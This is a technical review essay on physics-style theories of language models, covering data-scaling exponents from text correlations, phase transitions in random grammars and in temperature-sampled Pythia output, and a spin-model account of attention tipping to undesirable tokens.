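2. With P tokens of training text, sampling noise in the table is about P^−1/2. A pattern at distance n stands out only if n^−β is larger than that, up to a constant. So the prediction horizon, the farthest distance at which earlier tokens are useful, grows as P^(1/(2β)).
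3. Let H_n be the conditional entropy, the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach from the previous n tokens. It can only fall as n grows. Suppose that it approaches its final value, the irreducible loss, as n^−γ.
4. If a model makes nearly perfect use of everything within its horizon, its loss is about H_n with n set to the horizon. Its excess loss is then the horizon to the power −γ, which is P^(−γ/(2β)).

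The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β), and the RHM is a special case. In the running example, each doubling of the context divides the excess loss by about four, so γ is 2. With β = 3, the exponent is 2/6, or 1/3, as before.

The fourth step's assumption could easily be false, because a model might detect distant patterns long before it learns to use nearby ones well. Suppose that, after a given token comes within the horizon, the error in using it falls as P^−δ. Adding up these errors over all distances gives an overall exponent equal to the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The statistics of the text therefore determine the exponent only when δ is larger than γ/(2β).

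Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and models that count n-grams to fail this condition, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length. They checked the condition for a GPT-2-style transformer by measuring the model's loss at every context length up to 12 tokens. For each length, they estimated the lowest reachable loss, subtracted it, and examined how fast the remainder fell on large training sets. At all 12 lengths, the remainder fell faster than the required rate, γ/(2β).

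### Testing the formula on stories and encyclopedia articles

The tests used TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained new models on samples of different sizes from each collection. Most were GPT-2-style transformers with 98 million parameters, though some trained on WikiText-103 had up to 600 million. They also trained LLaMA-style transformers on TinyStories. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes through the text, and checked that larger models did no better, so that the amount of text would be the main limit on the loss.

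Measuring β requires only counting, but γ is harder to measure because no corpus is big enough to show what follows every possible sequence of 16 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models instead. A model's loss with n tokens of context cannot be below H_n, and for short contexts the loss stopped changing as the training set grew. They estimated γ from the values at which the loss settled.

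γ is less independent of the outcome than β is, because it comes from the same kind of model whose learning curve the formula is supposed to predict. Repeating the measurement with Mamba, an architecture that doesn't rely on attention, and with infini-gram, which looks up matching passages in the training text, gave consistent curves, which reduces this concern.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
| --- | --- | --- |
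| γ, from conditional entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, from correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | not available |

Each point is the lowest loss at one training-set size. The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and they overlap the predicted range in every row.

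For TinyStories, the formula predicts that ten times the text lengthens the horizon by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or about 3.7. It also predicts that this cuts the excess loss by about 35%, multiplying it by 10^−0.185, or 0.65. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/0.185), or about 42, times the text. For WikiText, ten times the text cuts the excess loss by only 28%, and halving it takes almost 140 times the text.

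The theory also predicts how the loss curves for different context lengths are related. For example, one curve might plot the loss on tokens with exactly four previous tokens against training set size, and another the loss on tokens with 16. According to the theory, using the longer context takes 4^(2β) times as much text, about 11 times for TinyStories, and multiplies the loss by 4^−γ, or 0.64. Rescaling the 16-token curve by these two factors should put it on top of the four-token curve. The researchers rescaled the curves for many context lengths this way, and the curves collapsed onto a single curve for both collections. The match became visibly worse when they moved β outside its measured range.

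I think this is the best quantitative prediction to come from a toy model of language so far, partly because many curves collapsing onto one is less likely to happen by chance than a single slope matching.

### Where the match is weaker

The uncertainty for WikiText is large. Its correlations follow a broken power law, with one exponent for distances up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted β to six distances in the first range, because the horizon fell within it. They took the central value of γ from three context lengths, the only ones for which the loss had clearly settled. They also set aside a bump in the correlations at about ten tokens. These choices are defensible, but they were published together with the result, so the prediction was not fixed in advance.

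The predicted exponents for the two collections differ by 0.044, about 1.6 times the combined standard error, so the theory's inputs only weakly support the claim that the exponents should differ. The measured slopes differ more clearly.

On TinyStories, but not on WikiText, the measured slope also gets smaller as the fit includes more points. The interval's midpoint drops from 0.186 with five points to 0.162 with twelve, which is below the predicted range. The theory predicts that the curve will flatten once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length, but an irreducible loss omitted from the fit would also flatten it.

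The LLaMA-style model's curves collapsed best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. If β were 0.65 for this model, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss curve remained compatible with 0.185. The two checks therefore need different values of β, and the paper does not explain why.

The horizon in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. That is long enough to capture grammar but not a long computer program or the plot of a novel.

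### Why other fits give larger exponents

Barkeshli and colleagues found data exponents from 0.36 to 0.55 on real text, depending on the training set-up and on whether the transformer had two or four layers. Several are close to 0.5. The exponents are two to four times as large as those for TinyStories and WikiText.

The first possible explanation is the treatment of irreducible loss, since adding a constant for it nearly doubled the Pythia exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues included that constant in all their fits. The appendix to the 2026 theory describes fitting straight lines to the measured learning curves on logarithmic axes, without the constant. Those fits use total loss, although the theory is about excess loss.

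If a share u of the total loss is irreducible, the slope of the total loss is the exponent of the excess loss multiplied by 1 − u. Barkeshli and colleagues found an exponent of 0.41 in one of their set-ups. For that exponent to produce a slope of 0.185, u would have to be about 55%, and for a slope of 0.141 it would have to be about 66%. These shares are quite possible, since fits to the Chinchilla data give an irreducible loss of about 1.8, which is two thirds of the total for a model with a loss of 2.7.

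So the missing constant is large enough to explain the gap, but neither appendix shows that it does. Showing this would require fitting both groups' curves the same way, with a constant in the fit for γ as well.

Prediction and measurement can still match when the constant for irreducible loss is left out. If a model's loss equals H_n at its horizon, the slope of the total loss against data is the slope of H_n against context length divided by 2β, whether or not part of H_n is irreducible. Leaving out the constant shrinks both slopes by the same factor, as long as both cover the same range of losses. The formula could therefore be right about the mechanism even if 0.185 is the wrong exponent for the excess loss. In that case, the 35% reduction for ten times the text would apply to the total loss over the tested range, and the excess loss would fall faster.

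Short context windows are a second possible reason for the gap. Barkeshli and colleagues trained their models with windows of only 50 or 100 tokens. Once the horizon reaches the edge of that window, a model can improve only by making better use of the tokens inside it, and Cagnetta and colleagues found that this kind of improvement is faster. The larger exponents may partly reflect this faster improvement.

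Barkeshli and colleagues trained on their text in a single pass, while the GPT-2-style models in the 2026 tests could make between 8 and 20 passes. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that a single pass lowers the data exponent, so more passes in their experiments would probably widen the gap. The texts also differ, and if the 2026 theory is right, different texts should have different exponents.

The same uncertainty affects the dispute with Liu and Gore, who argue that the exponent is 1/3 for every text. They could still be right even though the slopes are only 0.185 on TinyStories and 0.141 on WikiText, because an exponent of 1/3 would produce these slopes if 45% of the total loss were irreducible on TinyStories and 58% on WikiText. Simple stories would plausibly have the smaller share. Refitting the curves with a constant for irreducible loss would test both theories without new training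 runs.

### What should happen at larger scale

Developers train LLMs on trillions of tokens, with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say the most pressing open question is whether the horizon still limits the loss at that scale.

If the power laws continued to hold, training on 10,000 times as much text would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 190 based on the TinyStories figures, or 130 based on the WikiText figures. A horizon of 30 tokens would grow to roughly 4,000 to 5,600 tokens, which is far shorter than the longest contexts in use.

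The exponent β of the WikiText correlations changes at about 32 tokens. The theory therefore implies that the horizon should grow at a different rate once it passes that distance. The learning curve should bend there too, unless γ changes to compensate. Researchers could measure the second β, calculate the new slope and publish it before training the models. A bend with the predicted size and location would be much stronger evidence for the theory than another straight line, because few rival theories would predict it.

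### What the test says about trees

The final formula has no grammar parameters, so it predicts the same exponent for any text with the same β and γ, whether or not a tree produced it. The match on real text therefore supports the idea that models learn longer-range patterns as those patterns become distinguishable from sampling noise, but it doesn't support the RHM as a description of language.

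The RHM can't match the measurements with realistic settings. It predicts that β + γ equals (s − 1) × log v / log s, and the measured sum is about 1.2 for both TinyStories and WikiText. If every symbol splits into two (s = 2), a sum of 1.2 requires a vocabulary (v) of about 2.3 symbols, and larger splits require even fewer. The RHM's formulas are only accurate for large vocabularies, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it is far below the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary of the models tested.

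Testing the tree itself requires a prediction that depends on it. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) derived one in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* by comparing transformers with convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position. The RHM uses the same rules at every position of a given level, so once the network has learned to recognise synonyms near the last token, it can recognise them everywhere. It can then use the correlations between the last token and hidden symbols, which are stronger than those between the last token and distant groups of tokens.

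The number of sentences needed to recover ℓ levels of hidden symbols then grows as m^(ℓ+2) instead of m^(2ℓ+1). For a grammar with s = 2, v = 16 and m = 4, the formulas give:

| Hidden levels recovered | Sentences needed, transformer | Sentences needed, convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,365 | 1,365 |
| 2 | 21,845 | 5,461 |
| 3 | 349,525 | 21,845 |

The convolutional network's predicted exponent is twice the transformer's (1 instead of 0.5 for this grammar). Experiments with four-level grammars agreed with both predictions for several values of v and m. Training a transformer with the convolutional network's optimiser shifted its curve but didn't change the slope, so the optimiser wasn't responsible for the difference in exponents.

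The researchers also trained a network with local filters that could differ from one position to another. It improved as fast as the convolutional network for the first two steps, then slowed to the transformer's rate. This is good evidence that the convolutional network's advantage comes from sharing filters across positions.

The prediction looks doubtful for real text. In the experiment, the convolutional network's filters were exactly as wide as each branching of the tree and lined up with its branches. English phrases vary in length and have no fixed positions, so no filter could line up with all of them. Cagnetta and colleagues say that the advantage may not carry over to natural language, and their tests on text did not include convolutional networks. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, but this is only weak further evidence against the prediction, because developers choose an architecture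 for many reasons besides its data exponent.

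## Checking for phase transitions in toy grammars and in sampled text

Simulations of the random hierarchy model matched the predictions of its theory. But physicists have disagreed since 2021 about whether the random language model (RLM), the ensemble of grammars with random rule weights, has a phase transition between babble and structured text.

A phase transition is a change that becomes perfectly sharp as a system grows without limit. Finite systems change smoothly, so a steep curve at one size is weak evidence of a transition. Researchers have to repeat the measurement at several sizes and check whether the curve keeps getting steeper. If it doesn't, the change is a crossover, a gradual change from one kind of behaviour to another.

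This work uses two different temperatures. The grammar temperature is a property of the language, and changing it means drawing a new set of rule weights. The sampling temperature controls how predictable the program's token choices are when it generates text, and changing it leaves the probabilities that the grammar or model has learned the same. A phase transition as one temperature varies is not evidence of a transition in the other.

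### The dispute over the random language model

Each rule in the RLM has a weight proportional to e^X, where X is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/(2ε), and ε is the grammar temperature. At ε = 1, a typical weight differs from the median by a factor of about 2. At ε = 0.01, the factor is more than 1,000, so a few rules account for most of the total weight.

DeGiuli drew 120 grammars at each setting, about 7,200 in all, and sampled 200 sentences from each grammar. With N hidden symbols, the largest possible entropy per symbol is log N. The measured entropy stayed close to that maximum until ε fell to about 1/(log N)², or 0.07 for N = 40, and then dropped steeply. DeGiuli's explanation is that random-looking derivations far outnumber structured ones, but the structured ones use rules with larger weights, and at low grammar temperature the difference in weights matters more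 than the difference in numbers.

The drop was real, but Nakaishi and Hukushima argued in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model* (2021) that it was only a crossover. In the RLM, the shape of the tree does not depend on its symbols, and the probabilities for each symbol depend only on its parent, so the symbols along a branch form a Markov chain with N states. At any ε above zero, every rule has a positive weight, so the chain settles into one set of long-run symbol frequencies. These frequencies vary smoothly with the weights, and the distribution of the weights varies smoothly with ε. DeGiuli's measure of order depends only on the frequencies and the weights, so it cannot jump, even in an infinitely deep tree.

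This argument is exact for trees that never stop branching, and simulations supported it for trees that do stop. It covers any finite N. To test whether a transition might emerge as N grows, Nakaishi and Hukushima computed the Binder parameter, a statistic that is zero for a bell curve and usually jumps at a phase transition. They used at least 400,000 random grammars per setting, with N from 2 to 10. The parameter's curve had a dip that deepened as N grew but also moved towards a grammar temperature of zero. They concluded that there was probably no transition at infinite N either.

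Lalegani and De Giuli (2024), in *Robustness of the Random Language Model*, replied that the transition becomes sharp in an idealised limit. Their approximate formula for the entropy per hidden symbol was

log N − 1/(8ε).

Entropy cannot be negative, so the formula must break down by the time ε falls to 1/(8 log N). They also suggested that children go through the same transition at about 24 months, when the networks of words in their speech become more clustered. Nobody has measured a child's grammar temperature, so the comparison is based only on two curves that both start to rise.

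### Why the transition needs two limits at once

Two papers from 2026 identify the limit. They are De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, and Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*. Both let N grow without limit while ε shrinks towards zero, in such a way that the product

x = ε log N

stays fixed. The entropy then changes character at x = 1/8. A short calculation explains this number.

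1. A hidden symbol has N² possible expansions, so the total weight of its expansions is a sum of N² random terms e^X.
2. If the supply of rules were unlimited, most of that total would come from rules with X near 1/(2ε). Such rules are rare, but their weights are large enough to make up for it.
3. Among N² rules, the largest X is typically about √(2 log N / ε).
4. If this largest value exceeds 1/(2ε), the grammar contains many of the rules that matter, and the total averages out. If it falls short, those rules are missing and the few largest weights dominate.
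5. Setting √(2 log N / ε) equal to 1/(2ε) gives ε log N = 1/8.

The same calculation appears in the Random Energy Model, a standard toy model of disordered magnets. Just above x = 1/8, the entropy per hidden symbol is about (1 − 1/(8x)) log N, so it keeps growing with N. Below x = 1/8, it stays finite however large N is.

Giorlandino and colleagues found two earlier changes on the way down. At x = 1, two symbols with the same parent start to be correlated. At x = 1/2, some symbols become more common than others. The corresponding grammar temperatures depend on N only through its logarithm:

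| Hidden symbols, N | Possible branching rules, N³ | ε at x = 1 | ε at x = 1/2 | ε at x = 1/8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.054 |
| 40 | 64,000 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.034 |
| 1,600 | 4.1 billion | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.014 |

The table shows why small simulations misled both sides. Going from 10 symbols to 40 multiplies the number of rules by 64 but raises log N only from 2.3 to 3.7. Curves for different N therefore looked alike, as if they had already reached their limiting shape, when they were still far from it. Doubling log N from its value at 40 symbols would take 1,600 symbols and more than four billion rules. And anyone who holds ε fixed while raising N increases x, which pushes the grammar back towards babble. The transition then appears to slide away to zero, much as Nakaishi and Hukushima's dip did. (Their dip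 moved as a power of N, which is faster than the 1/log N of the new theory.)

Both sides were therefore partly right, since there is no phase transition with any fixed number of symbols, but there is one if the weights spread out at the right rate as that number grows. It is less clear whether the limit of infinitely many symbols tells us anything about language. Giorlandino and colleagues defend a large N by pointing out that marking each category for case, tense, gender and so on greatly increases the number of categories, but this doesn't explain why the grammar temperature should fall at the same time. Nakaishi and Hukushima had already questioned what an infinite set of symbols would represent, since linguists usually hold that people produce an unlimited number of sentences from a finite set.

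The new theory is also an approximation, since it averages over random weights but caps them at the largest value a finite grammar would probably contain. Its formula for the average log-weight of the rules in use bends at x = 1/8 and closely matches simulations, apart from a small error near the bend. Simulations also confirm how fast the entropy falls below the transition, though De Giuli had to adjust the curve's overall level to fit.

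### Letting neighbouring symbols interact

Nakaishi and Hukushima had suggested that a phase transition might need a context-sensitive grammar, in which the rules can depend on a symbol's neighbours. Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) simulated such a grammar with 20 types of symbol in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*.

In the main experiment, the program builds a sentence with two kinds of move. About once in 100 moves, it splits a symbol into two copies. Otherwise, it proposes changing a symbol to another type. It accepts the change if the symbol would match at least as many of its two neighbours as before. If the symbol would match fewer, the program accepts the change with a probability that rises with a temperature parameter. This parameter is part of the grammar and is unrelated to the temperature used when sampling from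 a trained model.

Toji and colleagues generated sentences of 16 to 4,096 symbols and found a transition at a temperature of about 0.24. Above it, correlations between distant symbols decay quickly. Below it, they decay as a power law at every temperature, not only at the transition. Physicists call this a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition. An earlier model from the same group also had one, but its symbols interacted over long distances, which can produce a transition even in ordinary magnets. The new model has no such interactions, so they can't explain its transition.

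The result is still surprising, because a line of units that interact only with their neighbours normally has no phase transition. Toji and colleagues think the transition occurs because the sentence grows. Two symbols that are now a thousand places apart may have been neighbours when the sentence was short, and some of their early agreement survives. In support of this, the transition disappears when symbols turn into finished words faster than they split, so that sentences stay short.

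They conclude that the transition comes from the intrinsic nature of language. But the simulation's symbols are interchangeable and have no syntax beyond copying, so it supports only the narrower claim that growth by insertion can act like a long-range interaction. An LLM adds tokens only at the end of a text, never between existing ones, so its text does not grow in the way that seems to cause the transition.

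### Fitting the new theory to language data

De Giuli and Giorlandino and colleagues compare the RLM with real text and with LLMs, in each case using data that already existed.

To compare the model with text, De Giuli estimated one of its parameters for seven languages, mainly from vocabulary growth (Heaps' law), and used it to calculate an exponent for the word-frequency distribution (Zipf's law). Six of the seven values fell within the error bars of the published measurements, and the French one was slightly too low. But the exponents of the two laws are also linked in any source that draws words independently from a power law, such as the Santa Fe process. Such a source has no grammar, so this agreement adds little support for the model's tree structure.

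The LLM data show how the loss of open models falls as they see more of the preceding text. Giorlandino and colleagues fitted the curve for OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their formula falls extremely slowly, roughly as

constant − ½ log log K,

where K is the length of the context. They adjusted the constant and one scale, and the curve then matched the data for contexts longer than about 130 tokens. Below that length their calculation has no solution. The fitted scale is the number of hidden symbols multiplied by a quantity close to √(8x), and it came out at 2.2. The same paper argues from Heaps' law that natural languages lie near x = 1/8, where √(8x) is 1. Together these imply a grammar with about two hidden symbols, in a theory that assumes a huge number of them.

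In the longer paper, De Giuli fits the same OLMo curve with a different formula, in which the loss approaches its final value as a power of K. De Giuli assumes that a model reading a document is working out which rules the document uses. The formula has three adjustable parameters per curve, and De Giuli tuned some fits by hand. It matches the curves for OLMo 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and DCLM well over most of their range, but at the longest contexts the predicted loss levels off while the losses of Llama and Qwen keep falling.

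The fitted values are hard to interpret. The fits give between 53 and 139 hidden symbols, while word frequencies give about 10,000. De Giuli shows that changing an assumed coefficient by a factor of 20 raises the fitted number to 10,000 and fits equally well, so the data hardly constrain the number of symbols. The fits also put x at roughly 0.02 or less, far from the transition. For Wikipedia text, the loss approaches its limit as K to the power −0.91. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the corresponding exponent in their theory as 0.265, using shorter contexts and no separate constant for the irreducible loss.

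Two formulas derived from the same toy model both fit the same smooth curve, which suggests that the curve is easy to fit. A better test would set the parameters using one model or corpus and predict the curve for another.

### Sampling Pythia at different temperatures

Nakaishi and Hukushima then looked for a phase transition in real models, this time varying the sampling temperature T. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2026) focuses mainly on the 160-million-parameter model in the open Pythia family. The researchers prompted it with only the start-of-text marker and sampled without the common methods that exclude unlikely tokens.

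An LLM has tens of thousands of tokens, far too many for reliable statistics on pairs, so the researchers used a tagging program to replace each word with one of 18 labels, mostly parts of speech. "I saw the film" becomes pronoun, verb, determiner, noun. They then measured how much more often than chance two positions a given distance apart both held a proper noun, the pairing that contributed most to the overall correlation. For this measurement, they generated 160,000 texts at each of three temperatures and analysed the first 1,024 labels of each text.

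| Sampling temperature | Correlation between distant positions | What the text looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | levels off above zero | the same phrases over and over |
| 1 | falls roughly as distance to the power −0.2 | close to ordinary text |
| 1.6 | falls faster, towards zero | incomprehensible |

With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the distance lowers the correlation by only 13%. At T = 1.6 the data were too noisy to show whether the decay was exponential, as it would be in a typical disordered system.

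To test for a true transition, Nakaishi and colleagues varied the length of the text. They added up the correlations between all pairs of positions and divided the sum by the length. The result equals the length multiplied by the variance, from one text to another, in the share of proper nouns. If distant words are nearly independent, the share averages out in longer texts, so its variance falls as 1/length and the result stays constant. If each text instead gets stuck in its own loop, some full of proper nouns and others with none, the share never averages out and the result grows in proportion to the length. In Pythia, the result kept growing with length at temperatures below about 1 and levelled off at higher temperatures.

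The low-temperature texts also varied more than they would if they all repeated a single kind of loop. A nine-label phrase that repeats forever produces peaks in the text's frequency spectrum at multiples of 1/9. The spectrum averaged over many texts gained peaks as the texts got longer.

The pattern held in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and in small models trained on Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. It also held when the researchers dropped the tagging program and recorded only whether each character was a space. That check matters because a tagging program built for English will assign a part of speech even to gibberish. The models are still small by current standards and were not fine-tuned.

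### How much of this depends on language

Nakaishi and colleagues make the broad claim that natural language itself sits at the border between a repetitive phase and an incomprehensible one. One of their arguments is that the transition is absent from an untrained model and appears as the model learns. At T = 0.6, the total correlation did not depend on length until training step 128 of 143,000, when it began to grow with length.

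That is very early in training. At step 128 most low-temperature texts repeat a single token, as in "the the the", and the finished model's varied loops appear only around step 1,000. The first sign of the transition may therefore require little more than a model that has learned which tokens are common and tends to repeat them. The later diversity of the loops is better evidence that the structure of language is involved, but Nakaishi and colleagues say that which structure produces it is still an open question.

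They also argue that the model predicts real text best at T = 1, close to the transition. But training minimises the model's loss at exactly that temperature, so a well-trained model of almost any source, even a biased coin, would do best there. The loss therefore cannot show that language is critical, the physicists' term for a system at a phase transition. Training does not guarantee that the correlations also change character near T = 1, so that finding does need explaining.

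### Power laws at every sampling temperature

The power law at T = 1 looks like a sign of criticality, because correlations in many physical systems follow power laws only at a phase transition. Kühn and Rosenow tested that inference with a toy model whose next-token probabilities they could calculate exactly.

Their main grammar is a binary tree of ten levels, with 16 symbols at every level. Each of the 256 possible pairs of symbols has exactly one parent, so every string is grammatical, but some are vastly more likely than others. They fixed the spread of the rule weights at a value that corresponds to an RLM grammar temperature of 0.02 and varied only the sampling temperature, rescaling the exact probabilities before drawing each token. They generated 20 million texts at each temperature and measured the mutual information between the last token and each earlier one.

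The mutual information fell roughly as a power law at every temperature. Raising the temperature weakened the correlations and steepened the decline, but the exponent changed smoothly. The mutual information did not plateau at low temperature or switch to exponential decay at high temperature. Three further sets of random rules gave the same result.

They also tried grammars that forbid most combinations of symbols. In one, each symbol could expand into only four of the 4,096 possible three-symbol strings. Raising the sampling temperature could not destroy the correlations, because a token with zero probability keeps zero probability at any finite temperature. The exponent stopped changing instead. When the researchers allowed rule violations 10% of the time, high temperatures weakened the correlations again, but there was still no phase transition.

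The tree explains this persistence. In Lin and Tegmark's derivation, any amount of noise per branch gives a power law, and changing the noise changes only the exponent. The 0.2 measured in Pythia would require each branch of a binary tree to preserve about 93% of the correlation, which is easy to arrange. (Kühn and Rosenow make this argument for a simple spin model on a tree and treat it as an interpretation of their results, since sampling temperature is not the same as the temperature of the spins.)

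The evidence is weakest at the highest and lowest temperatures. At high temperatures, the correlations soon become too small to detect with 20 million texts, sometimes leaving three or fewer distances for estimating an exponent. At the lowest temperatures, a power law fits only slightly better than an exponential. Its error is about 80% of the exponential's, compared with about 10% at T = 1 and above.

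Even so, the fixed-tree grammar shows that a power law at T = 1 does not require a phase transition. It does not explain Pythia's plateau at low temperatures. If the grammar were a good model of sampled text, Pythia's correlations should have kept falling at T = 0.4. They didn't, so something the grammar lacks must sustain them.

One candidate is the ability to loop. Every text in the toy has exactly 1,024 tokens, each with a set place in the tree, so no phrase can repeat indefinitely. An LLM's text has no such fixed structure, and a phrase that has already appeared several times often becomes more likely to appear again. Some physicists explain this with spin models. Another candidate is the network itself. At low temperature, an LLM writes text unlike anything in its training data and then has to predict how that text continues, whereas the toy's probabilities remain exact however odd the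 text becomes.

The two studies also used different statistics, with Kühn and Rosenow measuring mutual information between tokens and Nakaishi and colleagues measuring correlations between parts of speech. For a cleaner comparison, one could train a transformer on the toy grammar, sample from it at low temperature, and apply the same statistic to the samples and to the grammar's exact probabilities. If a plateau appeared only in the transformer's samples, the network would be the cause, since the language would be identical. Kühn and Rosenow list comparisons with trained models among their next steps.

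### Transitions without any interaction between words

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) provides a simpler control, a method for finding transitions without deciding in advance what to measure. The method compares a model's outputs just below a given temperature with its outputs just above it, and scores how well an ideal observer could tell the two apart. The score peaks at temperatures where the output changes quickly.

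They applied it to the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, using a prompt from a web page and generating 10 tokens each time. The score peaked at sampling temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. Below the first peak the model nearly always wrote the same thing, between the peaks it wrote varied, sensible text, and above the second it wrote nonsense. Other prompts moved the peaks considerably.

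Although this looks like three phases, Arnold and colleagues say the transition at the higher temperature is probably better described as a "crossover". They also tried a sampler that picks each word according to its overall frequency and ignores all the other words. It showed a similar transition, even though words that do not interact cannot have a collective phase transition.

A made-up vocabulary shows how this happens. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.5 and 50,000 rare words share the other half equally. At a sampling temperature of 0.8, the common word makes up 94% of the text. At 1.25 it makes up only 10%, because raising the temperature slightly increases the odds of each of the 50,000 rare words. The text goes from monotonous to chaotic over a narrow range around T = 1, even though the model has no grammar or memory, and the change doesn't depend on the length of the text.

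Nakaishi and colleagues' length test is useful because this sampler would fail it. The sampler's words are independent, so their total correlation would stay constant with text length at every temperature, while Pythia's grew.

A source with a short memory makes a tougher baseline for the length test. One example is the two-token Markov chain that repeats its last token with a probability of 0.85. At a sampling temperature of 0.2, that probability rises to 0.9998, and tokens 1,000 places apart still have a correlation of 0.71. In a text of about 1,000 tokens, this slow decay would look much like a plateau, and the total correlation would grow almost in proportion to length. But the chain has no phase transition, and texts of 100,000 tokens would make that obvious.

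Pythia's correlations at T = 1 fall slowly, as a power law, while the chain's fall exponentially and are negligible after 30 tokens. Pythia's plateau also begins just below T = 1, while the chain's begins at a much lower temperature, which keeps dropping as the texts get longer. Both differences favour a real transition in Pythia, but these experiments have no published control for either. An n-gram model built by counting word sequences in Pythia's training data could serve as one, since it would have realistic frequencies but a short memory. Tagging its output with the same program, at the same lengths and temperatures, would show how much of the apparent transition a short-memory model does not reproduce.

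## Testing spin models on output failures and on the order of learning

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, trace several output failures, including loops at low temperature, to attention itself. They treat tokens as interacting spins and derive a formula for when a model's output will tip from acceptable to undesirable. A second group used spins to study the order in which models learn, and that work has better support.

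### How attention becomes a set of spins

In a magnet, each spin is a small arrow, and the energy of two spins depends on how well they line up. Johnson and Huo describe a simplified attention head in the same terms.

1. Each token's vector is a spin.
2. The energy between the latest token f and an earlier token i is minus the dot product of their vectors, −S_f·S_i. Similar vectors therefore have low energy.
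3. At a physical temperature of 1, a state with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E), known as its Boltzmann weight. The head gives token i a weight proportional to e^(S_f·S_i), which has the same form. Machine-learning researchers call this step softmax.

The head averages the tokens' vectors using these weights, and the model writes whichever token has the largest dot product with the average.

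The algebra is exact for this simple head, but the analogy with a magnet is loose. Spins in a magnet all influence each other until they settle, whereas the earlier tokens in a head stay fixed and the "thermal average" is only a weighted average over them. A real head also applies learned matrices before taking dot products, so the score between two tokens usually depends on which one is attending to the other, whereas two spins affect each other equally. Johnson and Huo assume that the spins already include the effect of these matrices. Their basic derivation also leaves out word order, the layers that process each position separately, and the normalisation steps that keep vectors at similar lengths.

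### Counting the good outputs before a bad one

Call the prompt A, acceptable output B and undesirable output D. (The labels carry no moral content, and the same algebra describes output that tips from bad to good.) Suppose the head has read A and then written B n times. Its average is

r = wA + (1 − w)B,

where w is the weight on the prompt. The model writes D once r·D exceeds r·B, so the output tips when

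x = r·(D − B) = 0.

Substituting r gives

w A·(D − B) + (1 − w) B·(D − B) = 0.

For tipping to come after a delay, the first term must be negative, so that the prompt favours B, and the second must be positive, so that B itself favours D. Each new B then dilutes the prompt until it can no longer hold the output in place. In this head w = 1/(1 + n e^(B·(B − A))), and solving for n gives

n* = [A·(B − D)] / [B·(D − B)] × e^(B·(A − B)),

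rounded up to a whole number.

Johnson and Huo's example uses A = (0.383, −0.321, 0), B = (0.820, 0, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500, 0). The formula gives 0.143/0.038 × e^(−0.358), or about 2.65, so the head should write B three times. Working through the steps confirms it:

| Text so far | Weight on the prompt | x | Next output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −0.143 | B |
| AB | 0.41 | −0.037 | B |
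| ABB | 0.26 | −0.009 | B |
| ABBB | 0.19 | +0.004 | D |

Real transformers divide each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in each vector before applying softmax. With three entries, that raises the estimate to 3.08, which is close to the three Bs in the table, but a head that used the scaling would output four Bs.

The toy model shows the effect, and the formula predicts it exactly. But the effect depends on B having a larger dot product with D than with itself, which is possible only if D is longer than B (in the example, their lengths are 1.00 and 0.82). If all vectors had the same length, an output that started with B would never tip. The derivation leaves out normalisation, which makes lengths more equal and so could remove the effect from a real model.

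### What extra layers do

In July 2026 the two physicists extended the calculation to many layers. Each layer adds the attention average to the vector already at that position. If nothing else changes the vectors, the result after t layers is still a mixture of A and B, with a total weight of 2^t. The output therefore tips when the prompt's share falls below the same threshold as before, 0.21 in the example, although that share is calculated differently.

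Every layer puts some of the prompt back into every position, so extra layers delay tipping. The delay keeps growing with depth if attention spreads evenly, but stops growing after about five layers if attention concentrates on a few tokens.

The 2025 paper had suggested that depth makes the problem worse, because layers can move the vectors for good and bad content closer together. Both effects could exist in the same model, so the theory can't predict whether depth hastens or delays tipping until someone works out which effect is larger.

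Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, also tried the toy vectors in one complete transformer block, with 50 sets of random weights. D appeared in all 50 runs, at step 5 in 40 of them, compared with step 4 for the bare head. However, the attention weights were only slight random variations on weights that reproduce the bare head, so the result shows that the effect survives some noise, but trained weights could behave quite differently.

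### Sorting 21 real cases

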